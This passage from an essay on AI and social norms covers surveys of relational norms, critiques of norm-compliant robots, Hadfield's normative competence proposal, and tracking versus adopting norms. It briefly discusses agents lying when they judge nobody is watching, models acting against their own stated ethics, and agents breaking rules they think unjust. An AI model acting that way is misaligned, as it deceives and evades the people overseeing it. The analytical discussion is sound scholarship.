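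Reinecke and Earp describe a model that explains such differences by what a relationship is supposed to do. Its function may be care (help according to need, with no expectation of repayment), transaction (each side keeps track of what it gives and gets), hierarchy (one side has authority over the other) or mating (sex and finding or keeping a partner). In an earlier study, Americans expected a lot of care between siblings but little hierarchy or transaction. They expected more hierarchy and transaction, and less care, between a boss and an employee. These expectations predicted moral judgments, so refusing a reasonable order seemed worse at work, and ignoring someone's distress seemed worse between friends.

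Machines fit this scheme badly. On most accounts, an AI companion has no needs for its human friend to meet, and it is hard to say what would count as repaying it. The company that runs it is also a third party to the friendship and can change how the companion behaves.

In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues surveyed 432 American adults about the norms they expect in seven relationships, including teacher and student, supervisor and assistant, and close friends. Some participants read about two people, and others about a person and a superintelligent AI ten years in the future. Participants often resisted applying norms of care and mating to the AI. They also wanted the human to have at least as much authority as the AI in nearly every relationship, even when the human was the student and the AI was the teacher. Some norms carried over to the AI,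 such as the one against romance between teacher and student.

These findings are preliminary and concern an imagined machine, and some answers may reflect fear of superintelligence more than views about tutoring software. But they suggest that a robot tutor that learned its norms by watching human teachers would assume an authority many people wouldn't grant it. It would do better to learn from how people respond to robot tutors, though there may be few to observe at first. A tutor that *adopted* the human norm would be even more awkward, since it would think its students were wrong to ignore it.

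### Seven troubles

A machine could detect the right norm for its role and still do harm by following it. In 2023, two philosophers listed seven troubles with norm-compliant robots. They objected that much of robotics, including Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines*, assumes that norms are good behaviour which robots should learn.

Somebody has to choose the norms a robot follows, and designers tend to choose those of their own group. A reception robot in western Europe might ask visitors to uncover their faces, and so offend Muslim women who wear a veil. This has been called norm bias. Experts who choose the norms they consider best for people risk paternalism, as with a robot that ignores anyone who swears at it. Letting the users vote can lead to a tyranny of the majority. If 51% want the robot to follow a norm and 49% don't, almost half the users will think it behaves badly. Majorities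 have also supported norms as bad as racial segregation.

Observing people or asking them what they want can also mislead. The women in Bicchieri's veil example are in a situation social scientists call pluralistic ignorance. Researchers found the same among American students, many of whom binge drank because they wrongly thought their friends approved. A robot that follows such a norm adds to the false evidence that people want it. In other cases, people openly reject a norm but keep following it out of habit, which the philosophers call a path of least resistance. Office workers who believe in equality might still recommend a male voice for a robot that gives orders and a female voice for one that helps.

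A robot's norms can also become outdated. Many Europeans stopped shaking hands within weeks when COVID-19 arrived, and a robot that kept offering its hand would have encouraged a risky habit. But a robot that dropped norms after the first few breaches would abandon some that still held. When an office worker wore jeans twenty years ago, nobody could have told at the time whether they were only breaking a norm or also helping to end it.

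The seventh problem is that robots themselves change norms. Some people who regularly give voice assistants curt commands start to sound rude to one another. A nursing robot with perfect manners might persuade hospitals that machines can provide care, even if patients would prefer human carers. The philosophers want researchers to keep working on such robots, but recommend involving users, particularly minorities, in the design and checking whether people really endorse the norms they follow. They also suggest retraining robots as norms change, but a robot that keeps up with its users' norms can still help make those norms worse.

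### The case for normative competence

Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and her colleagues also emphasise that norms change and leave many cases unsettled. They conclude that machines need to become much better at handling norms. In one of their examples, an AI agent picks suppliers for a large retailer. A local official urges it to drop a supplier who opposed his re-election. Another supplier offers to make a false report about a competitor in return for a contract. The retailer can't write instructions for every such case, and checking each decision would defeat the purpose of having the agent.

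Their argument builds on a theory that Hadfield developed with the political scientist Barry Weingast. The theory tries to explain why people punish and how they come to punish the same things, whereas many theories of norms try to explain why people comply. If a group punishes the same things, its members will comply, because people avoid what others reliably punish. The group agrees on what to punish through what Hadfield and Weingast call a classification institution, which marks actions as acceptable or not. In a small band of foragers this might be just shared custom and discussion, while a modern state has courts and parliaments. The theory assumes only that agents pursue their own interests, so it can also cover machines.

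Ordinary people do much of the punishing when someone breaks a rule, for example by refusing to do business with a cheat. If agents that looked only at price and quality did most of the buying, cheats would have less to lose. This extends Hart's point about people who obey only from fear to a larger scale. Hadfield and her colleagues therefore want AI agents to follow rules and also help enforce them, by refusing to trade with those who break them.

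They distinguish normative competence from normative compliance. A competent agent detects sanctions, works out which actions caused them and adjusts. At first it doesn't know which actions its community punishes, or how, so it assigns probabilities to the possibilities and updates them. They call an agent competent to within ε if it does at most ε worse, on average across the communities it might find itself in, than an agent that knew the rules from the start. An agent can't reach ε = 0 if the only way to discover a rule is to break it.

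They measure compliance by "sanction regret", the number of extra punishable actions an agent takes compared with following the community's established pattern of conduct, with later actions given less weight. A café robot that pushed in ten times while nobody was looking could still be perfectly competent, because it got served sooner and was never sanctioned. But if nobody else pushed in, its sanction regret would be 10, or slightly less after the weighting. They model compliance on Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", an imagined fair-minded observer who helps a person avoid deserving blame as well as receiving it. An agent that kept its sanction regret low and helped enforce the rules would do most of what the adopter in the café does, whatever its motives.

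An agent that must coordinate with people would need somewhere to look up what its community accepts. Websites already use certificates to prove who they are, and Hadfield and her colleagues suggest extending these to show that an agent meets certain standards of behaviour. Reputation systems could track how agents have behaved. A third model is the shared database that platforms use to identify and block known child abuse images. Communities could keep similar databases for other purposes, such as listing the teaching materials that parents and teachers have approved for AI tutors.

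Their main proposal is a new kind of body, the Model Specification Institution. It would gather citizens or experts, chosen by democratic procedures and not by AI companies, to write down what agents should do and produce examples for training them. It would also answer questions that came up while agents were working. A retailers' association might set one up to commit its members' agents to resisting political pressure. When the agent in the example received the official's message, it could send the case to a human jury, or to a program that predicts jury verdicts and that people regularly check against real ones.

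This would help with some of the seven troubles. A standing body can update its rules, and a jury that votes in private might discover that hardly anyone likes a norm they all follow. Majority tyranny would remain a risk, because the majority can still outvote a minority in a democratic procedure. The proposal also creates a new danger, because a wrong answer from a body that millions of agents consult would affect all of them at once. When people interpret a norm for themselves, their mistakes vary and others can correct them. Anyone who gained control of the body could also change how all those agents behave without having to persuade people.

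### Tracking and adopting as design aims

Engineers could aim for agents that only track norms or for agents that adopt them. The choice affects how agents respond to bad norms, changing norms and temptations to defect, and it also affects accountability.

A tracker usually does less damage than an adopter when the norm is bad. Both would act as though the veil norm had support, but the adopter would also reproach women who broke it. But a tracker will copy a group that turns cruel, as Tay did, while an agent that had adopted a norm against cruelty could refuse. Whether adoption is safer depends on which norms the agent adopts, and the designer has to choose them without knowing every group the agent will meet.

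Trackers should also cope better with change, because they have no attachment to old norms. When people stop shaking hands, an adopter might disapprove of the first to stop and so slow the change down. But an adopter could switch even sooner than a tracker if it understood what the norm was for. An agent that saw handshakes as a way to show goodwill could have started waving instead as soon as it learned that a virus was spreading, while a tracker would have needed to see other people switch first. An adopter may not understand a norm's purpose, though, just as people often don't.

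Adoption has its clearest advantage when breaking a norm is profitable. Suppose an agent could save a retailer $200 by making a false statement about delivery times, with a 1% chance of discovery and a $10,000 penalty. The expected penalty is $100, so a tracker that follows norms only to avoid sanctions would make the statement. It would stop if the chance of discovery rose above 2%, but nobody can watch thousands of small decisions that closely, and a capable agent may be good at judging when nobody is watching. An adopter would not make the false statement even if discovery were impossible. Designers would still need evidence that an agent had adopted the norm, since language models can explain why an act is wrong and then do it during a long task.

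Helping to enforce norms is a similar test, because refusing to deal with a cheat costs money. A tracker will refuse only if it expects others to punish it for not refusing. Hadfield and her colleagues think such an expectation can itself be a norm. If so, a population of trackers might keep it going, but only as long as enough of them checked on the others. People may accept some kinds of enforcement from machines more readily than others. The ultimatum game gives some reason to think they would accept an agent that turned down an unfair deal. But the respondents who wanted a student to have as much authority as an AI teacher might not accept an agent that told them off.

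The simpler design seems better for accountability, because investigators need to know which decisions were the machine's. Symons and Abumusab give the example of anti-lock brakes, which release and reapply the pressure faster than a driver could notice, so the driver isn't responsible for those adjustments. If engineers build a tracker to record the reactions it predicted and the weight it gave them, investigators can trace a decision to the developers' choices. That record would be useful in court, though it could be embarrassing, for instance if it showed that the retailer's agent lied because it expected to get away with it.

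An agent that has adopted norms might turn down a profitable contract because it thinks the deal is wrong, or break a rule it thinks is unjust. Its owner would need to know why, so Hadfield and her colleagues want agents that can tell their owners what they are likely to lose because of a norm, and can distinguish a deliberate challenge to a norm from a mistake. Most people can follow an explanation in terms of reasons more easily than a list of weights, but the explanation may not be true, as with the model that persuaded itself its target was simulated. People might also blame an agent that talks about right and wrong and forget the company that built it.

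Suppose the car in Lisbon mounts the pavement to let the ambulance pass and runs over a pedestrian's foot. If the car was tracking local habit, its developers will have to defend letting it follow a habit that puts people at risk. If it judged for itself that the ambulance mattered more, they will have to defend letting a car make that judgment. The car can't pay compensation in either case, so the pedestrian will still need a person or a company to claim against.
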